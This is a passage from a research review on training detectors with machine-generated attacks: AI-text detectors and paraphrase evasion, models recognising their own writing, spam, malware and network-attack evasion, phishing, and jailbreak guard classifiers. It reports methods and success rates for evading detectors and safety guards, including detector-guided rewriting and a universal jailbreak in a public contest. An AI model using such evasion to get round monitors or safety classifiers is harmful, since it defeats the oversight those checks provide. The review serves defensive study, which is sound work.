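A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, choosing one, and repeating. Grover does this for an article's outlet, date, authors and headline as well as its text, so a user can supply a headline and get a matching article. Zellers and colleagues trained three sizes of the model on 120 gigabytes of news, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters. Readers rated Grover's rewrites of propaganda as more trustworthy than the human-written originals, with average scores of 2.42 and 2.19 out of 3.

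To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers added a marker at the end of each article and a layer that reads the network's internal state at that point and outputs "human" or "machine". They trained it on 5,000 generated articles and 5,000 real ones. They did much the same with two existing networks, GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 is an OpenAI text generator with the same architecture as Grover. BERT is trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides, and people use it mainly to classify text.

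Zellers and colleagues reported 92% accuracy for Grover and 73% for the best existing detectors. The full results for single articles, where guessing scores 50%, explain the gap.

| Detector | Detector's parameters | Accuracy on 1.5-billion Grover | On 355-million Grover | On 124-million Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
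| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% | 75.0% | 82.0% |

The detector that scored 92% was more than four times the size of any rival. Against the largest generator, the best rival in the table scored 70.1%, about 21 points lower. The gap was 9 points between detectors with 355 million parameters and under 4 points between the smallest ones. More than half of the 21-point advantage therefore came from size.

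Grover's scores also depended on the generator's size relative to the detector's. Each Grover detector scored 90% to 92% against a generator as large as itself, at least 98.7% against a smaller one, and no more than 79.5% against a larger one. In an easier test, the detector saw a real and a generated article with the same headline and had to pick the generated one. The small BERT outscored the small Grover on this test against the 355-million-parameter generator, 90.9% to 88.5%.

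In another experiment, a detector given only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover stayed at around 50% accuracy. Adding articles from the 355-million-parameter Grover to bring the training set to 5,000 raised accuracy to about 78%. A weaker attacker's output can evidently help train a detector against a stronger attacker, at least when the two are closely related models.

### What gives generated text away

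Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's success to two artefacts. The first is exposure bias. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a human text, but when it writes, it continues from its own words. Small oddities accumulate and push the text further from human writing. When Grover sampled words from its full probability distribution, it assigned them lower probabilities than the words in human text, and the difference grew with length.

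Developers usually limit this drift by excluding unlikely words. In nucleus sampling, the model chooses only from the most probable words whose probabilities add up to a set share, say 96%. This produces the second artefact, a lack of the improbable words that people sometimes use. If the model's probabilities are accurate, each word a person writes has a 0.96 probability of falling within the top 96%, and all n words of a text do so with probability 0.96ⁿ. That is 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words, so a long article with no words outside the top 96% is almost certainly generated. Detection was hardest at shares between 94% and 98%, where neither artefact was strong.

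A detector can identify that the tail of unlikely words is missing only if it can tell where the generator's tail begins. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is why Grover was the best detector of its own articles. But this ability depends on the pattern of one model's word probabilities, not on how convincing its articles are. Text that convinces people can even be easier for a machine to detect. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2020) compared common sampling methods and found that improvements had mostly helped to fool people, while introducing statistical abnormalities that automatic detectors pick up easily.

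### Writing skill or shared origin

Grover's detector had two advantages besides its ability to generate text. It had been trained on news, like the generator whose text it had to detect, and it started from that generator's weights at step 700,000 of an 800,000-step training run. Zellers and colleagues chose the earlier checkpoint to reduce the overlap between the two models, but the detector would still have had nearly the same word probabilities as the generator.

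GPT-2 helps to separate these advantages from writing ability, because it is a generator that lacks both. At around 350 million parameters, it beat BERT by two points against the largest Grover but did worse than BERT against the two smaller ones. BERT had received extra training on news, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that being a generator helps in itself. In their survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020) point out that nobody had tested whether BERT is best at detecting text that BERT wrote. If it is, Grover's result comes from the similarity between the detector and the generator.

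OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 contradicted Grover's result. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) trained detectors from RoBERTa, a BERT-type network that is not a generator and splits text into tokens differently from GPT-2. RoBERTa detected text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It also consistently beat GPT-2 models of equal size that were trained as detectors in the same way, even though they came from the same family as the model that wrote the text. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes a network better at detection.

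That explanation can't be complete, since BERT also reads in both directions and did worse than Grover. The amount of training data may account for some of the conflict. Jawahar and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect product reviews written by GPT-2 and found that it needed between 15,000 and 200,000 examples of each class to reach 90% accuracy, depending on the sampling method. Zellers and colleagues gave their detectors 5,000. A detector that shares its origin with the generator already encodes most of the generator's patterns, and this advantage should matter less when there are plenty of examples to train on.

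Solaiman and colleagues found that strong generators were useful as sources of training data for detectors. They trained one RoBERTa detector on nucleus samples from the smallest GPT-2 and another on nucleus samples from the largest. On the largest model's text, the first detector scored 79.3% and the second 96.0%. The second also scored 96.9% on the smallest model's text, so little was lost by training only on the stronger generator's samples.

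Neither kind of detector worked well on unfamiliar generators. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues (2020) tested Grover's released detector on political news from eight generators. Its F1, which combines precision with the share of the target class that a detector finds, was 0.81 on Grover's articles and 0.69 to 0.78 on articles from the other seven. Putting every article in the target class would score 0.67. Zellers and colleagues had earlier reported a promising 96% accuracy on news by the largest GPT-2.

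On a set split evenly between human articles and articles from the eight generators, the published precision and recall imply that Grover's detector caught about 87% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 44% of the human ones. The RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text did worse, classifying nearly everything as human. After further training on a fifth of the new articles, the RoBERTa detector averaged 0.97 across the eight generators. A small recurrent network that had never been a generator, trained on the same collection, reached 0.998 on Grover's articles, far above Grover's own detector. In these tests, training on examples from the generators being detected helped more than being able to generate text.

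### Detection by the generator's own probabilities

A text generator can also detect machine-written text without being trained to do so. The simplest method is to add up the log probabilities that the model gives to each word of a text and flag the text if the total is high. Solaiman and colleagues tried this with the largest GPT-2 on text that the GPT-2 models had written by choosing among the 40 most likely words at each step. Although it used GPT-2's exact probabilities, this method was less accurate (83% to 85%) than a basic classifier that looks only at single words and word pairs (at least 93% on the same kind of text).

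Later methods look at how the probability changes when someone alters the text. A program masks some words, has another model fill the gaps, and repeats this to produce many slightly different copies. The score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃) over the altered copies x̃

where p is the probability under the model doing the detecting. A generator tends to settle on wording that it finds more probable than the alternatives nearby, so most changes lower the probability. Suppose a generated passage has a log probability of −120 and its altered copies average −135. The score is 15. A human passage at −150, whose copies average −154, scores only 4, because its author was not choosing words by the model's preferences.

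With this method, the best generator is not necessarily the best detector. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested 23 models as detectors of text from 15 generators. Models were generally good at detecting their own output, which fits Grover's result, but small models were better at detecting text across generators. OPT-125M, a Facebook model with 125 million parameters, had an average AUROC only 0.07 below the generators' average on their own text. On text from ChatGPT, it scored 0.81. OPT-6.7B, from the same family but more than 50 times as large, scored 0.58, and the similarly large GPT-J scored 0.45, worse than guessing.

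The researchers also tested copies of several models saved at different stages of training. Each model's copies share the same architecture and data, but the later ones predict text better. The final copy was consistently the worst detector, and the best came from somewhere in the middle of training. This is direct evidence that, for this method, a better text generator is not automatically a better detector.

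Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a model gives high probability to text from generators of its own size or larger, and lower probability to text from smaller ones. A large model also predicts human writing well, so it gives human and machine text similar scores. A small model predicts human writing less well than the output of almost any generator. The method uses this gap to detect machine text, so small models make better detectors.

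Grover's larger detectors worked better, but they were trained on labelled examples. A larger network can be better at learning from labels to tell human text from machine text, even if its raw probabilities are no more useful for telling them apart.

### Training a paraphraser against a detector

Likelihood methods are easy to disturb, because rewording a text removes the generator's preferred wording. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, tried to deal with this through co-training. Their system resembles a GAN, with a paraphraser in place of the image generator and separate weights for the two players. A third language model, which stays fixed, first writes continuations of 160,000 human-written web documents. Each round then goes as follows:

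1. The paraphraser rewrites some of the machine-written texts.
2. The detector estimates how likely each rewrite is to be human, and the paraphraser receives that estimate as its reward.
3. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites.

Training stops when the detector no longer improves on a separate validation set, and the researchers keep the best version. This avoids a problem with GAN discriminators, which are least able to tell generated samples from real ones when the generator has fully succeeded.

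Hu and colleagues repeated the process for eight language models and tested on four collections of human writing. The table gives average AUROC.

| Detector | Original machine text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Entropy (the model's uncertainty at each word) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
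| Log probability | 0.887 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| DetectGPT (altered copies) | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |

GPT-3.5 took no part in training, so the last column tests the detectors on a held-out attacker. RADAR beat the next best method there by about 0.2. The likelihood methods fell below 0.5, meaning they rated the rewritten machine text as more human than the human text. In gaining this robustness, RADAR lost some performance on unaltered machine text, where three of these methods did slightly better. Hu and colleagues found that giving machine text more weight in training could reduce this loss. For one of the eight models, the change raised AUROC from 0.906 to 0.937 on original text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on GPT-3.5's rewrites.

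These figures don't show how much co-training helped, because the detectors' training data also differed. OpenAI's detector was trained on GPT-2's text without paraphrases, while RADAR was trained on newer text and paraphrases. A detector trained on the output of a paraphraser that never adapted might have done as well.

Detectors performed unevenly on text from generators they had not been trained on. A detector trained on text from Vicuna, a chat model built from Meta's LLaMA, achieved 95% of the LLaMA-trained detector's AUROC on LLaMA text. The LLaMA-trained detector achieved only 68% of the Vicuna-trained detector's AUROC on Vicuna text. On text from GPT-4, the best of the eight detectors reached an AUROC of 0.915, but only three exceeded 0.8 and three failed to beat OpenAI's older detector. Detectors generally transferred better when trained on text from instruction-tuned models. The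 size of the model that generated the training text made no obvious difference.

RADAR also classifies human writing as machine-written once GPT-3.5 has paraphrased it. Hu and colleagues count this as a success, and *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) likewise trains its detector to label rewritten human passages as machine text. This suggests that such detectors learn to recognise rewriting as well as authorship. If a student wrote an essay and asked a chatbot to improve the wording, the school's rules would determine whether a positive result was correct or a false accusation.

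*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) confirms that RADAR withstands ordinary paraphrasing, but finds that rewriting guided by a trained detector can evade every detector it tested. Training on a new attack may also reduce accuracy on other text. The detector in *MASH* (2026) learned to catch nearly all text from one rewriting system but became less accurate on text that nobody had rewritten. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) simulates several rounds between a detector that retrains on all earlier machine text and an evader that responds to the latest detector. It also reports success with a different defence, in which a detector trained only on ordinary machine text adapts to each new input without labels. If this result holds more widely, developers may be able to get some of the robustness they seek from attack training without using an attacker.

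Co-training also produces a better attacker. Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare RADAR's trained paraphrasers with the model they started from, and it judged the trained ones better. In a similar project, *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), the attacker succeeded in 61% to 74% of attempts against three detectors of other designs.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

Grover needed labelled examples to detect machine-written text. A stronger version of the claim would be that a model can recognize its own writing without them. Early studies disagreed on whether models can do this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to pick out their own text, which further training made very strong, while Davidson and colleagues found that models just chose whichever answer they thought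 best.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten then-current models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,000 texts those models had written. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as guessing. When asked only whether a text was their own, they averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on longer ones. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses about authorship named GPT or Claude models, and their written reasoning often associated those families with good writing. Models can also produce work that they cannot reliably judge, a related problem that researchers call the Generative AI Paradox.

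A model's internal activity can indicate whether it wrote a text even when its answer is wrong. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%, below chance. The researchers then used labelled examples to identify which patterns of internal activity were typical of a model's own text and which were typical of other text. Classifying new texts by these patterns, and steering the models' answers to match, raised the averages to between 66% and 88%.

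This shows that a model's internal activity differs between its own text and other text, but not that the difference arises because the model wrote the text. The method amounts to training a small detector on labelled examples, and the internal activity of any capable language model might contain patterns useful to that detector. One could test this by running the same texts through an unrelated model and checking whether its internal activity separates them equally well.

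G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, did compare models, using a different signal. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next word. Each of five chat models was more confident when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Because this held in both directions for every pair of models, the difference can't be due to one model's text being easier to predict in general.

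The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, even when the model read its own output. In the OLMo-3 family, where the researchers could follow one model through its training, the effect appeared when developers began training the model on example answers. Base models can generate fluent text, so generation alone evidently doesn't produce this kind of recognition.

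A model that recognises its own text may be recognising a style. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It identified its own summaries as its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never did so for human ones, a much better result than Bai and colleagues' models achieved. But it was about as likely to identify summaries by the base version of Llama as its own. When G. had the same model write in character, it later identified the text as its own with a probability of 0.89 if it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 if it had written as a pirate. An attacker often has to write in someone else's voice, so a model that relies on this kind of recognition would tend to miss its own attacks when their style is furthest from its usual one.

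## Spam, abuse and malware filters trained on generated evasions

A spam message has to sell something and a disguised virus has to run, whereas a fake photograph only has to look real. The need to keep an attack working limits how far spammers and virus writers can change it, so a filter's designers can try to predict the changes. They can calculate them, copy them from past attackers, or train a model to find them.

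### Anticipating the cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter starts as naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost changes that bring the total down to the threshold, and gives up if they cost more than a delivered message is worth. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold and the best words the spammer can add score −1.5 each. Adding four of them gets the message through. If each word costs 1 unit and a delivered message is worth 20, the spammer will add them.

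The improved filter works out which original spam messages a spammer would have altered to produce the one it received, and adds up their probabilities. This sum replaces the usual estimate of how likely a spammer is to send that message. A message that scores just under the spam threshold and contains several words strongly associated with legitimate mail now looks suspicious, because the easiest way to disguise spam would produce such a message.

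Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times worse than missing a spam message:

| Spammer's disguise | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Improved filter: spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
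| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

The improved filter regained nearly all the performance lost to the added words, and it blocked less legitimate mail. The second gain comes from the game's assumption that a spammer never sends plain spam when an easy disguise is available. The filter therefore gives a message that could easily have been disguised, but wasn't, zero probability of being spam and lets it through. It would do badly against a spammer who disguised nothing.

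The test spammer used exactly the strategy and costs the filter assumed, and knew the filter's scores. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how attackers could learn about a filter by probing it.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting, with the spammer adding words in each round. The improved filter beat the ordinary one every time, but the contest never reached a stable state. Once spammers had added certain innocent words, those words became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammers went back to using them. A GAN discriminator is similarly weak against fakes from earlier in training.

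### Imitating human attackers

People who try to get abuse past a filter leave examples of their attempts, even though no known formula describes their choices. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on such examples and used its output to train a classifier. Their two tasks were hate speech detection and natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

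For both tasks, earlier researchers had recruited people to write examples that fooled a classifier, retrained it, and repeated this for several rounds. Sinha and colleagues trained on an early round and tested on later ones.

The simpler method, direct imitation, trains a language model to write new attacks like the human ones. A second method adds a small classifier that steers the wording towards the intended label. It mostly recombines phrases from old attacks. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

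The table shows accuracy on the inference task. Every classifier also trained on the human attacks from round 1.

| Generated examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Word substitutions (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Word substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Steered imitations of ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
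| Direct imitations of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitations of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

With three possible answers, random guessing is right about 33% of the time. The classifier trained only on human attacks did no better than that on later rounds, and adding word substitutions to its training data did not help. Adding imitations of human attacks raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points, but the classifier still got more than half of the later examples wrong.

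The gain seems to come from the human examples. The same steered method helped far less when it imitated ordinary inference examples, and training for longer on the human attacks alone did not produce the gain. The generator was also about as good at the task as the classifier, so the gain did not come simply from a stronger model's knowledge.

The hate speech results are weaker. Steered imitations raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round they imitated, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the next two. The standard errors were about 0.02, so chance could explain the later gains. Neither direct imitation nor word substitutions improved AUROC on the later rounds.

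Statistical similarity to real attacks did not predict which training attacks helped. The direct imitations helped and TextFooler's examples did not, even though TextFooler's were closer to the round 2 attacks by a standard measure. TextFooler's examples also had the correct label more often (51% against 39%) and, when correctly labelled, fooled the classifier more often (98% against 87%). TextFooler changes a few words in existing attacks, which may keep its text statistically close to human writing without adding new information about how people attack.

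Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of human attacks available to the direct imitator while keeping its output at 10,000 examples. With 100 human attacks, accuracy on round 2 was 27.8%, below the 32.5% with no generated examples. Accuracy rose to 36.5% with about 1,000 human attacks and 39.1% with all 16,900. Generating 10,000 examples evidently did not make up for a shortage of real attacks.

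The training lowered accuracy on ordinary inference data. It is unclear how well the gain would last, because people had written the later attacks against other models, and Sinha and colleagues did not ask anyone to attack the improved classifier.

### Resemblance against quantity

Unrealistic attacks often take much less computation to generate, so a developer might hope that training on many of them would make up for their lack of realism. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, using text, malware and traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

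For text, they compared training on misspellings with training on TextFooler's synonym swaps. A classifier of offensive and inoffensive tweets got 18% of examples right when a different synonym-swapping program attacked it. Training on misspellings raised this to 28%, and training on TextFooler's examples raised it to 45%. Using four times as many misspellings did not help further. Training on TextFooler's examples therefore worked well against another program that swaps synonyms, although it worked poorly against people in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

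For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters Windows programs and checks that they still run. The original detector caught 76.3% of AIMED's variants. After training on variants of 1,500 programs, it caught 95.2%, and its accuracy on ordinary files rose slightly. Three other methods needed less computation but altered the detector's numerical inputs without ensuring that a working program could produce them. Detectors trained on their output caught between 75.4% and 76.8% of AIMED's variants, and increasing the number of examples to 6,000 made no difference. The comparison favored AIMED because it supplied both the training and the test attacks.

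The botnet results show that training examples don't always have to be realistic. A method that needs little compute produced examples that broke basic rules of network traffic and so could not have occurred in reality. Training on them still raised the share of realistic attacks the detector caught from 0% to 100% on one dataset. Both kinds of attack relied mainly on the same weakness, the detector's use of the amount of data sent from one network port. In the malware test, by contrast, the low-compute attacks and AIMED had changed the detector's inputs in different directions.

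So an unrealistic attack can be useful, but only if it exploits the same weakness as the real one, no matter how many examples are produced.

### Trained evaders and malware detectors

Hyrum Anderson, then at the security company Endgame, was an early advocate of training an attacker to improve malware detection. SecurityWeek's *Using Machine Learning for Red Team Vs Blue Team Wargames* reports his proposal for a contest "by which both models improve".

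*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a modest benefit from training a malware detector on generated evasions. The researchers trained an agent to make up to ten small changes to a Windows program. The agent's only feedback was whether the detector classified the result as malicious or benign. Its changes got 12% of unfamiliar ransomware files past the detector. After the researchers added 1,543 successful evasions to the detector's 100,000 training files, the agent's success rate fell to 8%.

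This is weak evidence for the value of a trained attacker. The test used at most 200 files, so the improvement amounts to about eight files and could be due to chance. The agent did not retrain after the detector changed, so it had no opportunity to find new weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues also gave no false positive rate for the retrained detector.

The agent evaded the original detector only slightly more often than random changes did. Across four collections of malware, the agent succeeded 10% to 24% of the time, and random changes succeeded 9% to 23% of the time. A developer could have collected nearly as many evasions by making random changes, without training an attacker.

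Anderson and colleagues also warned that the software that modified the files left unusual labels in them, and that the detector used such labels as evidence. Retraining may therefore have taught the detector to recognise the editing software, much as some image detectors learned the traces of a single GAN. Two of the ten evasions that the team checked failed to run properly, so they weren't working malware.

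Later evaders were much stronger. *MERLIN* (2022) describes two agents that evaded Ember, a malware detection model, 67% and 74% of the time. The better one also evaded a commercial antivirus product 70% of the time. A detector that resists a weak agent may not resist agents like these.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger defensive gain. The model under attack came from a commercial antivirus system and read reports of what programs did when run in an isolated environment. An agent learned to evade the model by editing these reports, using only changes that a real program could cause without losing its function. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the agent's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

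Editing reports also made the training practical. Rebuilding and running an altered program at every step would have taken an average of seven years on the team's equipment, while editing the reports took 45 hours. The defender's task is easier than the attacker's here, because an attacker has to build a working program.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that testing a detector against the agent used to train it overstates robustness, and that a proper test trains a new agent against the finished detector. They also prove that a detector's robustness equals one minus the success rate of the best possible attacker using the permitted changes. A trained agent may not be that attacker, so its failure doesn't prove that the detector is safe. The proof also covers only the permitted changes. The researchers cite evidence that training against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable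 to others.

### Disguised network traffic

In *GADoT*, Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues (2022) used a GAN to train a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests. They trained the GAN only on harmless traffic. A separate program then replaced some features of recorded attacks with values the GAN had generated. The GAN supplied varied, normal-looking values but never learned to generate attacks.

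For the tests, the researchers used a different tool to disguise real network traffic. They compared the GAN's values with values copied from real harmless traffic, and with changes calculated from the detector's weights. The table shows the share of attacks the detector missed.

| Disguise | Before retraining | GAN values | Copied values | Calculated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered timing | 61.5% | 1.8% | 16.6% | 31.2% |
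| Split packets | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 20.2% |
| Altered packet flags | 50.7% | 0.0% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Extra packets | 34.9% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 14.9% |

The GAN helped most where real harmless traffic lacked the values the attacker used, as with packet flags. In other cases, copying real values achieved much of the gain. The test disguises did not come from the GAN, so the detector can't have succeeded just by recognising the GAN's output. But the training had altered every feature the detector used, including those the test disguises changed. Also, no attacker adapted to the retrained detector.

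Abdelaty and colleagues describe the loss in ordinary detection as slight. On undisguised attacks of one type, precision fell from 99.85% to 97.39%. The detector caught every attack before and after retraining, so these figures imply that false alarms rose from about 1.5 to 27 for every 1,000 attacks caught, an 18-fold increase. For the other type of attack, precision rose slightly, from 98.7% to 99.0%.

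Chaitou, Robert and colleagues tested their detectors against new attackers in *Threats to Adversarial Training for IDSs and Mitigation*. They trained a GAN to disguise denial-of-service attacks, added its output to a detector's training data, and then trained 50 stronger GANs to evade the resulting detector. Nearly all the attacks that the original detector would otherwise have caught got past it. About 61% got through when the generated examples amounted to twice the original dataset, 17% at five times and 9% at ten times.

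The number of training attacks clearly mattered here, unlike in Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the training attacks came from the same kind of generator as the test attacks and changed the same features, so more examples gave better coverage of the weakness being tested. Better data selection also helped. The researchers removed the fewer than 1% of normal examples that a disguised attack could match exactly, which reduced evasion from 61% to 43%.

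On traffic without disguised attacks, the detector trained on the largest set caught 82.2% of attacks, down from 85.1%, while its precision rose from 85.8% to 88.4%. It flagged slightly less of this traffic than before, so the drop in evasion can't be the result of a lower threshold. But the new attackers were still GANs and the recorded traffic was old, so these results don't show how well the detector would work against a human attacker today.

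### Phishing written by language models

Language models can generate almost any number of training messages for phishing filters. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) combines 47,575 generated messages with 623,000 real ones. The generated phishing is closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing is, which should make it harder to catch. But messages that are harder to catch aren't necessarily better for training, as TextFooler's high success rate showed.

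Generated messages can also be of poor quality. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes an attempt to generate test messages with ChatGPT and Llama. Safety training made the models less likely to write convincing phishing, and only 88 of about 300 messages passed a manual check. Starting from real messages may produce better examples. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) presents 19,800 variants of 3,300 real emails and records where each came from. Researchers could use that record to avoid splitting variants of the same email between the training and test sets.

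*LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) tests generated training data more directly, by comparing detectors trained with and without it on three families of malware. Detectors trained only on real examples were nearly perfect. Adding examples from a language model made them slightly worse, mainly because they missed more malware, while false positive rates typically stayed below 4%. Detectors trained only on generated malware did much worse at detecting real malware.

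Performance was nearly perfect to begin with, which left little room for improvement, so generated examples might still help where real ones are scarce. But Sinha and colleagues' imitator needed about 1,000 human attacks before it clearly helped, so the method is least dependable against a new kind of attack.

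## Jailbreak and prompt injection classifiers trained on machine-written attacks

A guard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads a user's prompt, a web page or the main model's answer and labels it safe or unsafe. The application blocks whatever the guard flags, so the main model doesn't have to recognise the attack itself. Self-play methods, by contrast, mostly train the main model to refuse.

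To build a guard, developers typically take a small pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs the probability that a text is harmful. They train it on labelled examples and choose a threshold for flagging, such as 0.5. Labelled jailbreaks are scarce, especially outside English, and so are harmless prompts that look dangerous, but a language model can write both.

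### Training data written from rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained jailbreak classifiers on machine-written examples in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model used the rules to write many prompts and answers of both kinds. The researchers then varied these examples by translating and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

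People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that draws detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested a later version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. This version increased refusals of real users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, and it raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a public contest against a guarded model in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prototype may therefore have done better partly because it was stricter.

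The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Smaller classifiers screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The system also uses linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. Together these changes cut computation 40-fold compared with running the large classifier on every exchange, and the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic attributes these gains to what the classifiers read and when they run, rather than to a stronger attacker.

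The main results compare a guarded model with an unguarded one, so they show that the whole system works but not how much the generated attacks contribute.

### Rewarding a generator for the guard's mistakes

A developer can also train the generator to find prompts that the guard gets wrong. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, did this to build DuoGuard, a guard for English, French, German and Spanish. Their classifier has 0.5 billion parameters, and their generator is a language model with 8 billion parameters and no safety training. They began with about 2 million labelled examples from public collections, 81% of them in English. Each round then has five steps:

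1. The generator writes eight new prompts in a chosen language from each labelled example, which the researchers call a seed. It follows one instruction for harmful seeds and another for harmless ones, and each new prompt inherits its seed's label.
2. The untrained version of the generator rates how harmful each new prompt is. The researchers discard prompts whose rating doesn't fit the inherited label, along with refusals and prompts whose length differs too much from the seed's.
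3. The current classifier labels the remaining prompts, and the researchers add the ones it gets wrong to the training set.
4. They retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged set.
5. They train the generator on pairs of prompts made from the same seed, making the one that fooled the classifier more likely and the one that didn't less likely.

Unlike a GAN's discriminator, DuoGuard's classifier keeps training on the examples from every earlier round. Training rewards the generator both for attacks that the classifier misses and for harmless prompts that it wrongly flags.

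The inherited labels can be wrong. If the generator turns a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, the prompt keeps the label "harmful", and a classifier that correctly calls it safe is marked wrong. Without the ratings in step 2, the generator could earn rewards by writing such mislabelled prompts, and the classifier would then train on them.

Deng and colleagues tested how much the selection of prompts matters in the first round. The scores are averages of F1 over six benchmarks.

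| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Seed examples only | 63.3 |
| Seed examples and all generated prompts | 64.1 |
| Seed examples and selected prompts | 70.8 |

The generated prompts helped very little until the researchers filtered them. But the filtering removed mislabelled and low-quality prompts as well as easy ones, so the result doesn't show that prompts are more useful when they fool the classifier.

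The generator had not yet been trained when it wrote the first round's prompts, so the 7.5-point gain came from an ordinary language model's output, filtered with the classifier's help. The finished classifier averages about 73.4 over the four languages. If that figure covers the same tests as the table, all the later training added less than 3 points, and that training used more data as well as a trained generator. Deng and colleagues don't compare trained and untrained generators on equal amounts of data.

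The language of the added prompts is another likely cause of the improvement. Only 13% of the prompts added in the first round were in English, and the largest gains were in Spanish and German, which had the fewest seed examples. Some of the benefit may have come simply from training on more Spanish and German text.

The finished guard compared well overall with much larger ones, but its advantage was uneven. These are its F1 scores on the English tests, alongside those of LlamaGuard3, a guard from Meta.

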